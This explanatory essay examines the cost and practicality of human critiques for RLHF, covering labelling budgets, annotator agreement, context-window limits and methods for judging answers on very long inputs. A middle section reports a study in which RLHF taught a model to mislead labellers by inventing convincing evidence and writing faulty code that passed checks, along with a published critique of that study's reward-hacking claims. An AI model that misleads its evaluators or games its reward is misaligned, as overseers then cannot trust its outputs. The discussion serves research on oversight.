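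The same sum buys much less expert feedback. At $125 an hour and the median times in *JudgmentBench*, it covers 3,750 legal comparisons or about 1,500 rubric scores. At $1,000 an hour, it covers about 470 comparisons or 190 scores. The actual numbers would be lower because some judgements took much longer than the median.

HelpSteer3 skipped prompts longer than 4,000 words and those that called for answers of more than 2,000 words, because they required more effort than its vendor contracts covered. Very long inputs are also a problem because they take so long to read.

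### Scarce experts and missed flaws

Even with a higher budget, developers may not get good critiques, because few people can find a subtle error in a contract or a proof, and those who can usually have other work. According to Lambert, developers have to book labellers for mathematics and coding weeks in advance, and vendors tend to serve large and well-known customers first.

Even qualified labellers miss faults. In HelpSteer3, three labellers reviewed an answer to the two-word prompt "Tourism marriage", which was a long list of facts about destination weddings. One called the answer perfectly helpful, and another called it mostly helpful but named no fault. Only the third, who also called it mostly helpful, gave feedback that an editor could act on, pointing out that some of the list was generic, such as a separate item saying that a wedding abroad can bring "unique experiences".

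Written work also needs more checking. The labellers for *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for text, images and other media, wrote their own criteria for judging each item. The project discarded 23% of items because the criteria were invalid and then another 15% because labellers' preferences conflicted. Although these were criteria rather than critiques, bad writing led the project to discard more items than disagreement did.

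### Why agreement is hard to measure

Developers usually check comparisons by having several labellers judge the same pair and counting how often they agree. This works less well for critiques. When four labellers judged the same 100 items for CH-Wang and colleagues, they agreed moderately on which answer was better (kappa 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their agreement on exactly which passages to highlight and why was negligible. They may still have agreed about the faults, because nobody had asked them to mark every one, and a labeller might well have accepted a fault that someone else had marked.

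Filtering can also produce high agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for its comparisons, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. But Wang and colleagues calculated it after keeping only the three closest judgements for each pair. If five labellers score a pair −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3, where negative scores favour the first answer, the filter keeps −2, −2 and −1 and drops the scores of both people who preferred the second answer. Filtering may well remove mistakes, but agreement among the remaining scores does not measure how reliable the original labellers were.

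One way to compare two critiques is to count the points they share. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) does this for a model's critique and a human one:

precision = shared points / points in the model's critique

recall = shared points / points in the human critique

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the model's critique of the Moon answer names the error about the shadow and complains that the answer is too long. The human critique names the same error, but also complains that the answer never names the phases and that the opening is dull. The model's critique then has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 score of 0.4. All four complaints may be justified, yet the model's score is lower because it noticed a problem that the person left out. The same work also has a model judge directly whether a critique is accurate, which avoids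 this problem but depends on the judge being right.

Another approach is to combine critiques from several labellers. For *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), three labellers assessed each pair of creative texts, and Google's Gemini-3-Flash merged similar points, removed vague ones and settled conflicts. The combined list covers more faults than one person is likely to find, but the developer pays for three critiques to get one list and relies on a model to resolve the labellers' contradictions.

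Critiques may be easier to judge by their results. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), three doctoral students judged critiques and the refinements made from them. Pairs of students agreed on which critique was better 58.5% to 63% of the time, and on which refinement was better 73.5% to 79.5% of the time. But a good critique can lead to a poor refinement if the model fails to follow it.

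### Whether fewer, more expensive labels are enough

A developer might accept all these costs and buy fewer labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* offers some support for this, claiming that "quality beats volume". People fully verified fewer than 500,000 of its comparisons, a few percent of the training data, and their work produced most of the improvement. But that is still a lot of labels, and they were carefully checked comparisons. The result supports spending more on each label, but it doesn't show that the money should go toward written critiques.

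In the $15,000 example, critiques are better value only if a choice with two 75-word critiques is worth more than 2.4 choices without critiques, or more than 6.7 if the critiques are 300 words each. Some experiments with reward models have found savings of this kind, but with critiques written by models. The training method also has to use the text of the critiques, which an ordinary reward model does not.

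By the formula of Aouad and colleagues, going from 8,600 comparisons to 3,500 lowers the ceiling on improvement by only about 5%. The 300-word critiques are riskier on this budget because they leave only 1,300 comparisons, fewer than the about 2,000 that reward models needed to do much better than chance in experiments by Gao and colleagues. A developer with so little money would probably do better to buy comparisons first.

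A smaller set of labels must also be more accurate and cover enough kinds of prompt. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of preference choices, but a wrong critique can lead the model to change something that was right. Critiques may also go out of date. Lambert stresses that preference data works best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, and notes that Meta collected such data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. If each new version of the model makes different mistakes, the developer may have to buy new critiques at every stage.

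Developers can use human critiques to train a critic that comments on answers from later models. This spreads the cost of the critiques over many uses, but the critic has to be good enough to improve those answers. HelpSteer3's critic helped models whose answers its labellers had never seen, including Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. But when Wang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter versions of the critic and editor on the same human data, the Nemotron model's Arena Hard score fell from 85.0 to 83.9.

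## Fitting the task, the answer and the critique into one context window

When a model revises an answer in the light of a critique, five pieces of text have to share the context window:

source + question + answer + critique + refinement ≤ window

Suppose a user pastes in an article of 1,400 tokens, about 1,050 words, and asks a 50-token question about it. The answer, the critique and the refinement take 150 tokens each. The total is

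1,400 + 50 + 150 + 150 + 150 = 1,900

These 1,900 tokens leave 148 in the 2,048-token window of early RLHF, and the instructions to the model will use some of those. If the refinement still has faults, another critique and refinement add 300 tokens, bringing the total to 2,200, which is 152 over the limit.

The developer then has to leave something out. Dropping the first answer and its critique brings the total back to 1,900, and the developer can do this for any number of rounds. But the model then no longer has the first critique, so it may repeat the old fault. Dropping the oldest text is worse, because that is the article, which the model needs most. Chat interfaces can work this way, on a "first in, first out" basis, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of documentation for its Claude models.

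### A window of a million tokens

Windows are now far larger. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, 513 times as large as the one above. The model can read up to 922,000 tokens and write up to 128,000. With the same article, about 3,000 rounds of critique and refinement would fit within the reading limit. OpenAI followed this model with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the same month, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists its window as a million tokens.

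A big enough task can still fill such a window. Suppose the source is a computer program of 800,000 tokens and the request takes 1,000. The answer rewrites 60,000 tokens of code, the critique takes 20,000, and the refinement is as long as the answer:

800,000 + 1,000 + 60,000 + 20,000 + 60,000 = 941,000

Another round would bring the total to 1,021,000 tokens, which still fits in the window. But the model would have to read 961,000 tokens before writing the new refinement, which is over the input limit of 922,000.

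Longer inputs also cost more. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so refining the answer about the article costs about 2.5 cents. When the input exceeds 272,000 tokens, the input price doubles and the output price rises by half, so the first refinement of the program would cost about $22. That is small compared with the cost of an expert's time, but training may require many thousands of refinements.

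### How small windows shaped the early data

In 2020, developers mostly made text fit the context window by discarding long examples. Stiennon and colleagues started with about 3 million Reddit posts and kept 287,790 after removing duplicates, posts on unsuitable topics and posts over their 512-token limit. They then dropped posts whose reference summaries were shorter than 24 tokens or longer than 48, which, with some smaller filters, left 123,169. A longer summary can cover more of a post, so they kept the lengths similar to separate writing quality from length, not to fit the window.

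A post could pass the length filter and still be too long for the trained models, whose 512-token input also had to hold the title and the name of the forum. When an input was over the limit, the software cut the post at a line break. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a study of how to reproduce the project, gives an example of a 519-token input, seven tokens over the limit, that lost its last paragraph and shrank to 449 tokens. People often put the outcome of a story or their actual question at the end, so a cut like this can remove what a summary most needs to mention.

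The same 512-token limit applied when Stiennon and colleagues tested these models on news articles. It may have done little harm, because journalists tend to put the main facts first. Labellers even preferred the first three sentences of an article to the reference summary.

Ouyang and colleagues gave InstructGPT a context window of about 2,000 tokens, removed prompts longer than 1,000 tokens and limited answers to 1,000 tokens. A prompt and an answer of full length therefore left no room for a critique. Their training used no critiques, but the limit on prompts kept the model from practising tasks with long inputs, such as summarising a long contract. Summaries made up only 4.2% of the prompts in the comparison data, and questions about a supplied text another 2.6%, so the limit probably mattered less to their customers at the time than it would now.

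Some of these limits are still used even though context windows have grown. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes training on the same Reddit posts with summaries of at most 50 tokens, on the grounds that the task requires only short ones. Results from this dataset are still useful for comparing training methods, but they provide little evidence about long documents.

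### When the judge cannot see the source

Cutting a text does more damage if the judge needs the missing part to reach a verdict. This is central to a dispute about an experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on QuALITY, a reading test whose passages average about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and wrote an argument for its choice. One version of the experiment used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on such arguments, and the other used one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

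Labellers then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. RLHF hardly improved the model's accuracy, but it raised labellers' approval of its answers by 6.0 percentage points with the specialised reward model and 9.4 with the general one. Wen and colleagues also looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Labellers' acceptance of these wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the specialised reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general one. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the labeller cited them as the reason for agreeing.

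An experiment with programming problems gave a similar result. The reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise, and labellers had ten minutes to check each program. The share of faulty programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Wen and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF can teach a model to mislead people without its developers intending it.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a blog post for the machine learning conference ICLR, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was right. The policy received the story, but the software cut it off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the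 average length, although Llama 2 could have read 4,096. GPT-4o, which Chandna and colleagues used to check the shortened stories, judged that 86% to 88% of them didn't contain enough to settle the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the policy ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repaired the experiment for the general reward model by using Llama 3.1, which has a window of 128,000 tokens, giving the whole story to both the policy and the reward model, and having the policy reason before it answered. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. In another run they kept the new model and prompts but, as in the original, withheld the story from the reward model and shortened it for the policy. Accuracy then hardly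 rose above chance. The missing text therefore explains very well why the policy had not learned to answer correctly.

The missing text explains less about the misleading behaviour. Chandna and colleagues blame it entirely for reward hacking, which they define as a rise in the reward while accuracy falls. But accuracy did not fall in the run where they removed the text again, so the new model or the new prompts must have made a difference too. They also tested only one of the two reward models on the stories. They did not repeat the study with people, so nobody knows how often labellers would have accepted the repaired model's wrong answers.

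The programming experiment had a milder form of the same problem. The software cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions because they were longer than 384 tokens. The policy's programs were also limited to 384 tokens, and Chandna and colleagues suspect that this limit encouraged dense code. If so, it may partly explain why the trained model's programs were harder to read, which Wen and colleagues had taken as a sign that the model was learning to get past human checks.

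Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an earlier version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They point out that popular training software commonly truncates text, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts even if the largest laboratories can. They left the story out of the reward model's input to imitate people who have no time to check a long article.

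The point about people is a good one, since a labeller reading 250 words a minute covers only 750 words in three minutes, a fifth of an average QuALITY passage. But the reply doesn't address the policy. A model that rarely sees the evidence cannot learn to answer correctly, so persuasion was almost the only way it could earn more reward. In a separate test, Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, and the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. The main experiment is good evidence about training with a judge who cannot check the answers, but much weaker evidence about RLHF in general.

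Critics have the same problem as reward models. A critic that has not seen the story can object to an argument's tone or logic, but it cannot check whether a quotation is accurate. A developer who shortens the source to make room for a longer critique may therefore get a worse one.

### What larger windows leave unsolved

Training on long texts takes a lot of computation because of attention, the step in which a language model calculates how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. A text of n tokens has about n²/2 pairs, which is 2 million for 2,048 tokens and 551 billion for 1,050,000. A window 513 times as large therefore has about 263,000 times as many pairs. Total computation grows less steeply than this, because other parts of it grow only in proportion to length and developers have found forms of attention that need less computation. Training also takes more memory than reading,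 since the computer normally has to store intermediate results for every token until it has calculated how to adjust the model.

PPO adds to the compute needed because each text passes through several models: the policy, the starting model, the reward model and a value model, which predicts the final score from the text so far. In the summary project, Stiennon and colleagues made the policy, the reward model and the value model the same size and trained on a million sampled summaries. At 560 tokens for each post and summary, that is at most 560 million tokens. If every source had 100,000 tokens, the total would exceed 100 billion, at least a third of the 200 to 300 billion tokens used in the models' initial training.

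Even moderately long texts can be difficult for a small research group. Each of Chandna and colleagues' runs with full stories took about three days on eight A100s, a type of NVIDIA chip for data centres. They could do only one run at a time and often waited days for the chips. This was one reason they did not test the change of model and the change of prompts separately.

A model may also make poor use of text that fits in its window. Anthropic tells developers that what they put in the context matters as much as how much space there is. The newest models do well on tests of long inputs. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* reports that Google's model scored 95.2% on GraphWalks, which tests reasoning over 256,000 to a million tokens. This result, from Google itself, is a reason not to assume that models ignore distant text. But a test question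 usually states exactly what to look for, while a model with forty old critiques in its prompt has to identify for itself which of them applies to the paragraph it is writing. A high score on GraphWalks may not carry over to that task.

Feedback also accumulates faster than context windows grow. The 245,000 critiques in HelpSteer3, at about 100 tokens each, total about 24.5 million tokens. They would fill GPT-6 Astra's context window 23 times, even without the answers they criticise.

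Researchers had this problem with labelled examples when ChatGPT's context window held only 4,096 tokens. *Pushing the Limits of ChatGPT on NLP Tasks* (2023) describes two solutions. One was to spread the examples over several prompts and take a vote among the results. The other was to train a smaller model on all the examples and use it to find the ones most similar to the current input. A developer could look up old critiques in the same way. This would work for familiar faults, but a search for similar answers may well miss a critique of a very different answer with the same mistake.

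### Making the feedback smaller

A developer can also reduce the space that feedback takes up. The table shows four ways to do this with the 1,400-token article, for which two rounds with full critiques needed 2,200 tokens. The 200-token rubric is hypothetical.

| Change | Tokens needed at once | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten both critiques to 74 tokens | 2,048 | Some reasons or repairs disappear |
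| Split the critique into 50-token points and apply one at a time | 1,800 | The model reads the article again for every point |
| Condense many critiques into one rubric | 1,950 | Faults specific to one answer disappear |
| Train the policy on the refinements | 1,600 | Training is costly and hard to undo |

The simplest way to make everything fit is to shorten the critique. In 74 tokens, or about 55 words, a critic can still write: "In the third paragraph, the Earth's shadow causes lunar eclipses, not the crescent. Explain that we see only part of the lit half." This includes the location, the error and the fix. Zhang and colleagues got no benefit from tripling the length of their critiques, so critics can probably shorten many long ones. Subtle errors in proofs are an exception, because without the working the reader has to take the objection on trust.

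If the critic splits a critique into single points, the model can address them one at a time, discarding each before going on to the next. Each request then totals 1,800 tokens, however many points there are. With three points, the model processes 4,950 input tokens overall instead of 1,750, although OpenAI charges only a tenth of the normal price for input it has stored from an earlier request. Splitting suits unrelated faults, such as a wrong date and a missing source. It works badly if one point calls for a fuller explanation and another for a shorter answer, because the model never has both in its context window.

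A rubric is useful when the same complaints keep coming up. It takes 200 tokens whether it sums up fifty critiques or fifty thousand, and a developer can use it for every new answer. But the policy would not have learned what was wrong with the Earth's shadow from a criterion such as "explains causes correctly". Somebody also has to decide which complaints to include, and a rare but serious fault can easily be left out.

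Training removes the critique from the prompt. The critique has to fit in the window only once, when a model uses it to write the refinement. The policy then trains on the article, the question and the refinement, which together take 1,600 tokens. Any number of critiques can contribute in this way. However, a developer can quickly delete a wrong critique from a prompt, while removing its effect from a trained model generally takes more training. Training also requires a model that the developer can fine-tune. OpenAI lists fine-tuning as unsupported for GPT-6 Astra, so customers can put critiques in its prompt but would have to choose another model to train on them.

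## Judging answers that depend on very long inputs

With very long inputs, the labeller's reading time is a tighter limit than the model's context window. One million tokens is about 750,000 words, which Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* compares to ten copies of the first Harry Potter novel. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that rate, a million tokens takes

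750,000 / 238 ≈ 3,150 minutes ≈ 52.5 hours

According to Education Progress' *Does reading speed matter?*, most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute. At that speed, an input of 750,000 words takes about 42 to 71 hours to read, or roughly five to nine eight-hour days without a break. These rates are for ordinary prose, and a labeller checking an answer about a contract or a computer program will read more slowly and go back to earlier pages.

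A developer can reduce the reading time per answer by having the labeller read the source once and judge several answers. With twenty answers, it falls to about 2.6 hours per answer. But a reward model probably learns less from twenty judgements about one source than from judgements about twenty different sources.

Critiques also add proportionally less time when the input takes longer to read. At 15 words a minute, a labeller needs 40 minutes to write 300 words on each of two answers. That made the work almost seven times as long as choosing alone in the earlier example with shorter texts, but it adds little more than 1% to 52 hours of reading.

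### Fewer and more expensive labels

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, discussed whether people can supervise answers that depend on very long inputs. Google had used RLHF for Gemini 1.5, which could take inputs of a million tokens or more. Dai thought it would be too expensive to have people read varied inputs of that length from scratch. He supposed that Google's labellers had judged a narrow range of inputs they already knew, and that the model had to generalize from these to all others.

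Dai doubted that this works reliably. He cited someone who had worked on RLHF for Gemini and found that larger models exploited the reward model's errors more, so developers had to keep collecting comparisons. Greenblatt agreed that developers were probably relying on generalization from easier cases, but argued that training selects for answers that exploit the reward model, so such exploitation is weak evidence about whether preferences learned on short inputs carry over to long ones.

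He suggested that after plenty of RLHF on short inputs, a model might need only about a thousand samples with long inputs. A $2 million budget would then allow $2,000 per sample, enough for perhaps ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time.

In ten hours, an average reader can read 142,800 words, or about 190,000 tokens, which is less than a fifth of a million-token input. Reading the whole input would cost about $10,500 at the same hourly rate, so the $2 million would buy only 190 samples. An engineer can search a large program for the relevant files instead of reading all of it, but this helps less with finding what an answer leaves out than with checking what it says.

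The figure of a thousand samples is a guess. It is half the number of comparisons that reward models needed in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, but those models had no earlier training on short comparisons.

Greenblatt also proposed combining hundreds of thousands of cheap labels with a thousand careful ones. One part of the reward model would learn to predict the cheap label, and another would learn how far the careful label differs from it. A hundred skilled employees, each spending five days per label, could produce the careful labels in 50 days. A person can read about 760,000 tokens in five eight-hour days, but at $200 an hour the thousand labels would cost $8 million. Greenblatt doubted that any developer had started collecting labels this expensive, and he expected people who spend this long on a judgement to get help from a model.

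Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, gives a more general version of this argument. Scalable oversight means techniques for judging what an AI system does even when the system is very capable. Shlegeris thinks the more central case is a large number of actions, each of which a person would understand after enough investigation, but which are too numerous to investigate them all. People often picture a different case, in which an action is so subtle that no human could ever understand it. Because people can't investigate everything, a developer has to decide how much human work to spend on each action, and that decision determines which problems people will catch.

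Shlegeris suggests that if large models learn more from each label, the best strategy may be to buy far fewer labels and spend much more on each, and he calls for research on the trade-off. He also distinguishes oversight with low throughput, which produces too few labels for its budget, from oversight with high latency, which produces them too late. A labeller who reads for 52 hours has both problems. The label arrives more than a week later, and by then the policy may have changed so much that it no longer produces answers like the one the labeller judged.

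### Reward models and long inputs

If people can't read the source, a developer can ask a model to judge the answers. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works with generative reward models, which write an explanation as well as a verdict. Their benchmark, Long-RewardBench, contains 1,900 tasks with sources of up to 128,000 tokens. In 1,000 of them the judge picks the better of two answers, and in the other 900 it ranks two to four. The pairs cover seven kinds of task, including questions about documents, summaries, code and mathematics.

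Tang and colleagues took questions, sources and reference answers from existing tests and had various models answer the questions. They scored each answer with an automatic measure, such as how closely a summary's wording matches the reference. To make some answers worse, they cut off part of the source given to the answering model, removed the passages with the clues, or added thousands of tokens of irrelevant text. The better answer in a pair typically scored 40% to 80% higher than the worse one.

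This method produces labels for very long inputs without anyone reading them. But it measures agreement with automatic scores rather than with human judgments. A model that saw only half the source may also make different mistakes from one that saw all of it and misread it.

In a first experiment, Tang and colleagues tested two general models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B, and two trained as judges, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B and Selene-1-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B. They used pairs from questions about a single document and from artificial reasoning problems, with 150 pairs for each of seven length ranges. Below 1,000 tokens most of the models did well, and Skywork-Critic got almost every document question right. At 4,000 tokens all four fell below 50%, the score expected from guessing. None was consistently above 50% at greater lengths, and the 70-billion-parameter models did hardly better than Qwen3-8B.

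A drop at 4,000 tokens is surprising, since these models can read much more than that. The drop doesn't appear in every task in the benchmark. Across all seven kinds of pair, Llama-3.3-70B got 74.9% right at 4,000 tokens, and Selene-1-Mini stayed between 51% and 59% at every length. Long inputs can make these judges unreliable, but the first experiment doesn't show that every reward model fails beyond 4,000 tokens.

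### How a judge can do worse than guessing

At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.3-70B got none of the reasoning pairs right. Random guessing on 150 pairs would get about 75 right. A model that had only lost track of the source should score about the same as random guessing, so a score of zero needs another explanation.

Part of the answer is that some outputs contain no usable verdict. When Tang and colleagues inspected the outputs, they found that judges with long inputs often ignored the required format. If an invalid output counts as wrong, then

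accuracy = share of valid verdicts × accuracy of the valid verdicts

Suppose that a judge gives a valid verdict on 60% of pairs and is right about 70% of those. If missing verdicts count as wrong, its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, which looks worse than chance. If the developer tossed a coin for the other 40% of pairs, accuracy would rise to 62%. A judge that guessed, and gave a valid verdict on only half the pairs, would score 25%, and coin tosses would raise that only to 50%. The first judge's verdicts therefore carry some information about which answer is better, and the developer could recover more of it by asking again or by forcing the model to choose between A and B.

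Tang and colleagues found two other kinds of failure. Some judges followed the format but ignored the source and based their verdict on the answers alone. Others wrote an explanation that favoured one answer and then chose the other. The second failure matters particularly when training on critiques, because a critique that contradicts its verdict gives the policy opposite signals.

The usual ways of enlarging a context window didn't solve these problems. Tang and colleagues tried two of them on Con-J-Qwen2-7B, a judge with a window of 32,000 tokens. One changes how the model represents the position of each token, and the other trains it on longer texts. Both made the model somewhat better at judging long inputs but considerably worse at judging short ones.

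### Training judges for longer sources

Tang and colleagues then developed a two-stage training method. The first stage teaches the judge to find the relevant evidence and follow the format. A strong model receives only the passages relevant to the question, which makes its judgement more reliable. The researchers then put back irrelevant passages until the source reaches the length they want. The smaller judge sees the full source and learns to reproduce the strong model's verdict on the short version. The training data also includes ordinary short examples, which help the judge keep its earlier skills.

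The second stage makes the judge's verdicts and explanations agree. Several strong models score each answer separately and explain their scores. The researchers treat an explanation whose score fits the consensus as the preferred output and those whose scores deviate as rejected ones. They then train the judge on these preferences with a variant of direct preference optimization. Both stages together took at most 36 hours on eight A100 chips.

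Qwen3-8B's average on the whole benchmark rose from 31.3 to 38.6 after the first stage and to 43.9 after the second. Con-J-Qwen2-7B rose from 27.5 to 43.7. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.9, so the small trained judges did slightly better than a much more capable general model. But Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model without this training, scored 42.7, so a developer who can run a larger model may gain little from training a small one.

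Guessing would average less than 50 on this benchmark because it includes rankings, so an average of 43.9 can still be above chance. Tang and colleagues put the average for random choices at 37.5. They count a random order of three answers as right one time in six, and of four answers one time in 24, which is correct if a judge has to get the whole order right. But their appendix defines the score as the share of answers in the right position. By that definition, random orders would score 33% and 25%, and the average for guessing would be about 43.4. If the appendix describes what they measured, the trained Qwen3-8B barely beat chance overall.

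The results for pairs don't have this problem. The table gives accuracy by length of source, where guessing would score 50%.

| Length of source | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B after both stages | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K tokens | 53.9 | 60.3 | 74.9 | 61.4 | 57.9 |
| 8K | 48.2 | 51.8 | 59.7 | 57.1 | 49.0 |
| 16K | 34.9 | 55.5 | 44.5 | 59.6 | 57.5 |
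| 32K | 23.4 | 53.3 | 32.8 | 64.2 | 56.5 |
| 64K | 44.8 | 64.7 | 45.7 | 69.8 | 64.7 |
| 128K | 25.2 | 87.0 | 36.5 | 80.8 | 80.9 |
| Average | 38.4 | 62.1 | 49.0 | 65.5 | 61.1 |

Training made Qwen3-8B a better judge at every length, with the largest gain at 128,000 tokens. But three of the judges did best with the longest sources, which suggests that the longest pairs were easier to tell apart. The mix of tasks also changes with length, so comparing the rows doesn't isolate the effect of length. At 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, the trained judge was only a few points better than chance. Its score on RewardBench, a test with short inputs, fell from 81.5 to 78.1 after training, though Con-J-Qwen2-7B's score stayed about the same.

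Even an imperfect judge can be useful in training. Tang and colleagues had a model write two answers to each of 4,000 prompts with long sources, and a trained judge, Con-J-Qwen2-7B, picked which answer the model should learn from. The model improved on LongBench, a test of long-document tasks. It got worse when it learned from the dataset's own answers, and a judge trained only on short inputs did not effectively help.

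Standard reward models gained only about two points from the same kind of training data. Tang and colleagues say strong ones were already accurate. Standard reward models also have an advantage in such a test because their output is always a number, which cannot break the format or contradict an explanation.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Google's recent result on GraphWalks suggests that newer models find information in long texts much more reliably, so the scores are better evidence of how judges fail than of how often current judges fail.

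### Scoring an answer in parts

*LongReward* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) does not need a judge that can handle the whole source at once. GLM-4, a general language model, scores each answer from 0 to 10 on four dimensions, and the average is the reward.

The first two dimensions are helpfulness (whether the answer does what the user asked) and logicality (whether it avoids contradictions and reasoning errors). For these, GLM-4 reads only the question and the answer, writes an analysis and gives a score.

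Faithfulness is the share of an answer that the source supports. GLM-4 breaks the answer into factual statements, usually one per sentence. For each statement, a search program finds the five most relevant passages of 128 tokens each. GLM-4 reads these and gives the statement 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. With n statements and a mark aᵢ for each,

faithfulness = 10 × (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

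If an answer makes ten statements, of which seven have full support, two partial support and one none, it scores 8.

To judge an answer's completeness, GLM-4 processes the whole source in chunks of 4,096 tokens, so a source of 64,000 tokens makes 16 chunks. It extracts whatever is relevant to the question from each chunk, then reads all the extracts together and judges whether the answer has left out anything important.

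Checking an answer's statements against their passages takes the same time however long the source is. For twenty statements, the passages come to 20 × 640 = 12,800 tokens, which a person could read in about 40 minutes. Checking completeness takes longer as the source grows, because the person has to read all of it. That would take 3.4 hours for 64,000 tokens and 52 hours for a million.

Zhang, Hou and colleagues used 464 pairs of answers that they had rated by hand to test whether LongReward's scores match people's preferences. LongReward matched the human preference on 66.2% of pairs, compared with 58.3% for an ordinary reward model that never saw the source and 57.1% for GLM-4 when it received the entire source with both answers and chose directly. Removing either the faithfulness score or the completeness score lowered LongReward's agreement to 57.8%, so its advantage over the ordinary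 reward model seems to depend on checking both qualities against the source.

The researchers then used LongReward to train two models, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B, on questions about documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Each model wrote ten answers to each question and was trained with direct preference optimization to favor the answer with the highest reward over the one with the lowest. On long-document tasks graded by GPT-4o, Llama's average score rose from 55.0 to 59.9 and GLM's from 56.6 to 62.1.

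Training with the reward model that had no access to the source also improved both models, raising Llama's average to 56.2 and GLM's to 59.9. GLM's gain was more than half of its gain from LongReward. Some faults in answers about long documents, such as a missed instruction or a muddled argument, are visible in the answer alone, and a developer may be able to fix those first at much lower cost.

Two of the researchers also compared Llama's answers before and after training without knowing which was which. They preferred the new answer on 54% of the questions and the old one on 8%, and called the rest ties. This is encouraging, but there were only 50 questions, and the judges had helped to design the method.

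The trained models wrote longer answers with more facts. Llama's went from about 22 facts per answer to 33, and the share that the source supported rose from 91.9% to 92.9%. That works out to about 2.3 unsupported facts per answer, up from 1.8. The faithfulness score improved, but a user who needs every statement to be right would find slightly more to correct.

LongReward needs tens of calls to GLM-4 for each answer, and its search can miss evidence. Five short passages may be enough to confirm a date, but not to confirm that "the contract never mentions late payment", which depends on the whole contract. It is similarly hard to tell from 640 tokens of a novel whether a character gradually loses faith in a friend.

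### Summaries of summaries

The two remaining methods reduce what a human judge has to read. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3, which could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, to summarize novels that averaged more than 100,000 words. A program divides the book into sections, and the model summarizes each one. The model then summarizes groups of these summaries and repeats the process until one summary covers the whole book. The input for each step also includes as many earlier summaries from the same level as will fit.

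As in ordinary RLHF, labellers compare two summaries of the same text. They judge each summary only against the model's input, which is either a section of the book or a set of shorter summaries, so nobody has to read the whole book. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting feedback on whole-book summaries without this method would cost more than 50 times as much per example. Reading times give a similar ratio. At 260 words a minute, Brysbaert's average for fiction, a 100,000-word novel takes about 6.4 hours to read, while 2,048 tokens take about six minutes.

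To test the result, Wu and colleagues paid people to read entire books. Two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5, scores that labellers also gave to some human-written summaries. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than people's, and many read like lists of events.

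Training on summarizing the opening sections of books and on one step of combining those summaries worked about as well as training on every level. This partly supports Greenblatt's idea, since feedback on small pieces of text improved summaries of whole books. But the model never had to process a whole book at once, because every step, including the last, was a short summarizing task much like those it was trained on.

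The method can fail when the meaning of a passage depends on distant text in the book. In one section of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for another's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the section and wrote that he had proposed marriage. A labeller judging the next level up would see the proposal in that summary and could reasonably approve a combined summary that repeats it.

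Small details can disappear in the same way. A clue in a mystery may seem too trivial to include until the last chapter, and resentment may build slowly through remarks too minor for any single summary to mention. Even if each level kept an important detail 90% of the time, only 73% of such details would remain after three levels. Whole-book summaries were rated lower than the summaries from any of the separate steps. Added errors are easier to check than omissions, because a labeller who doubts a statement can trace it back through the summaries to the original passage but has no reason to look for a clue that the final summary leaves out.

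### Answers that quote their evidence

A model can also show the labeller the evidence for its answer. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-based web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages, and it then wrote its answer from those quotes. Labellers saw the quotes beside the answer, so they didn't have to do their own research to judge whether the evidence supported it.

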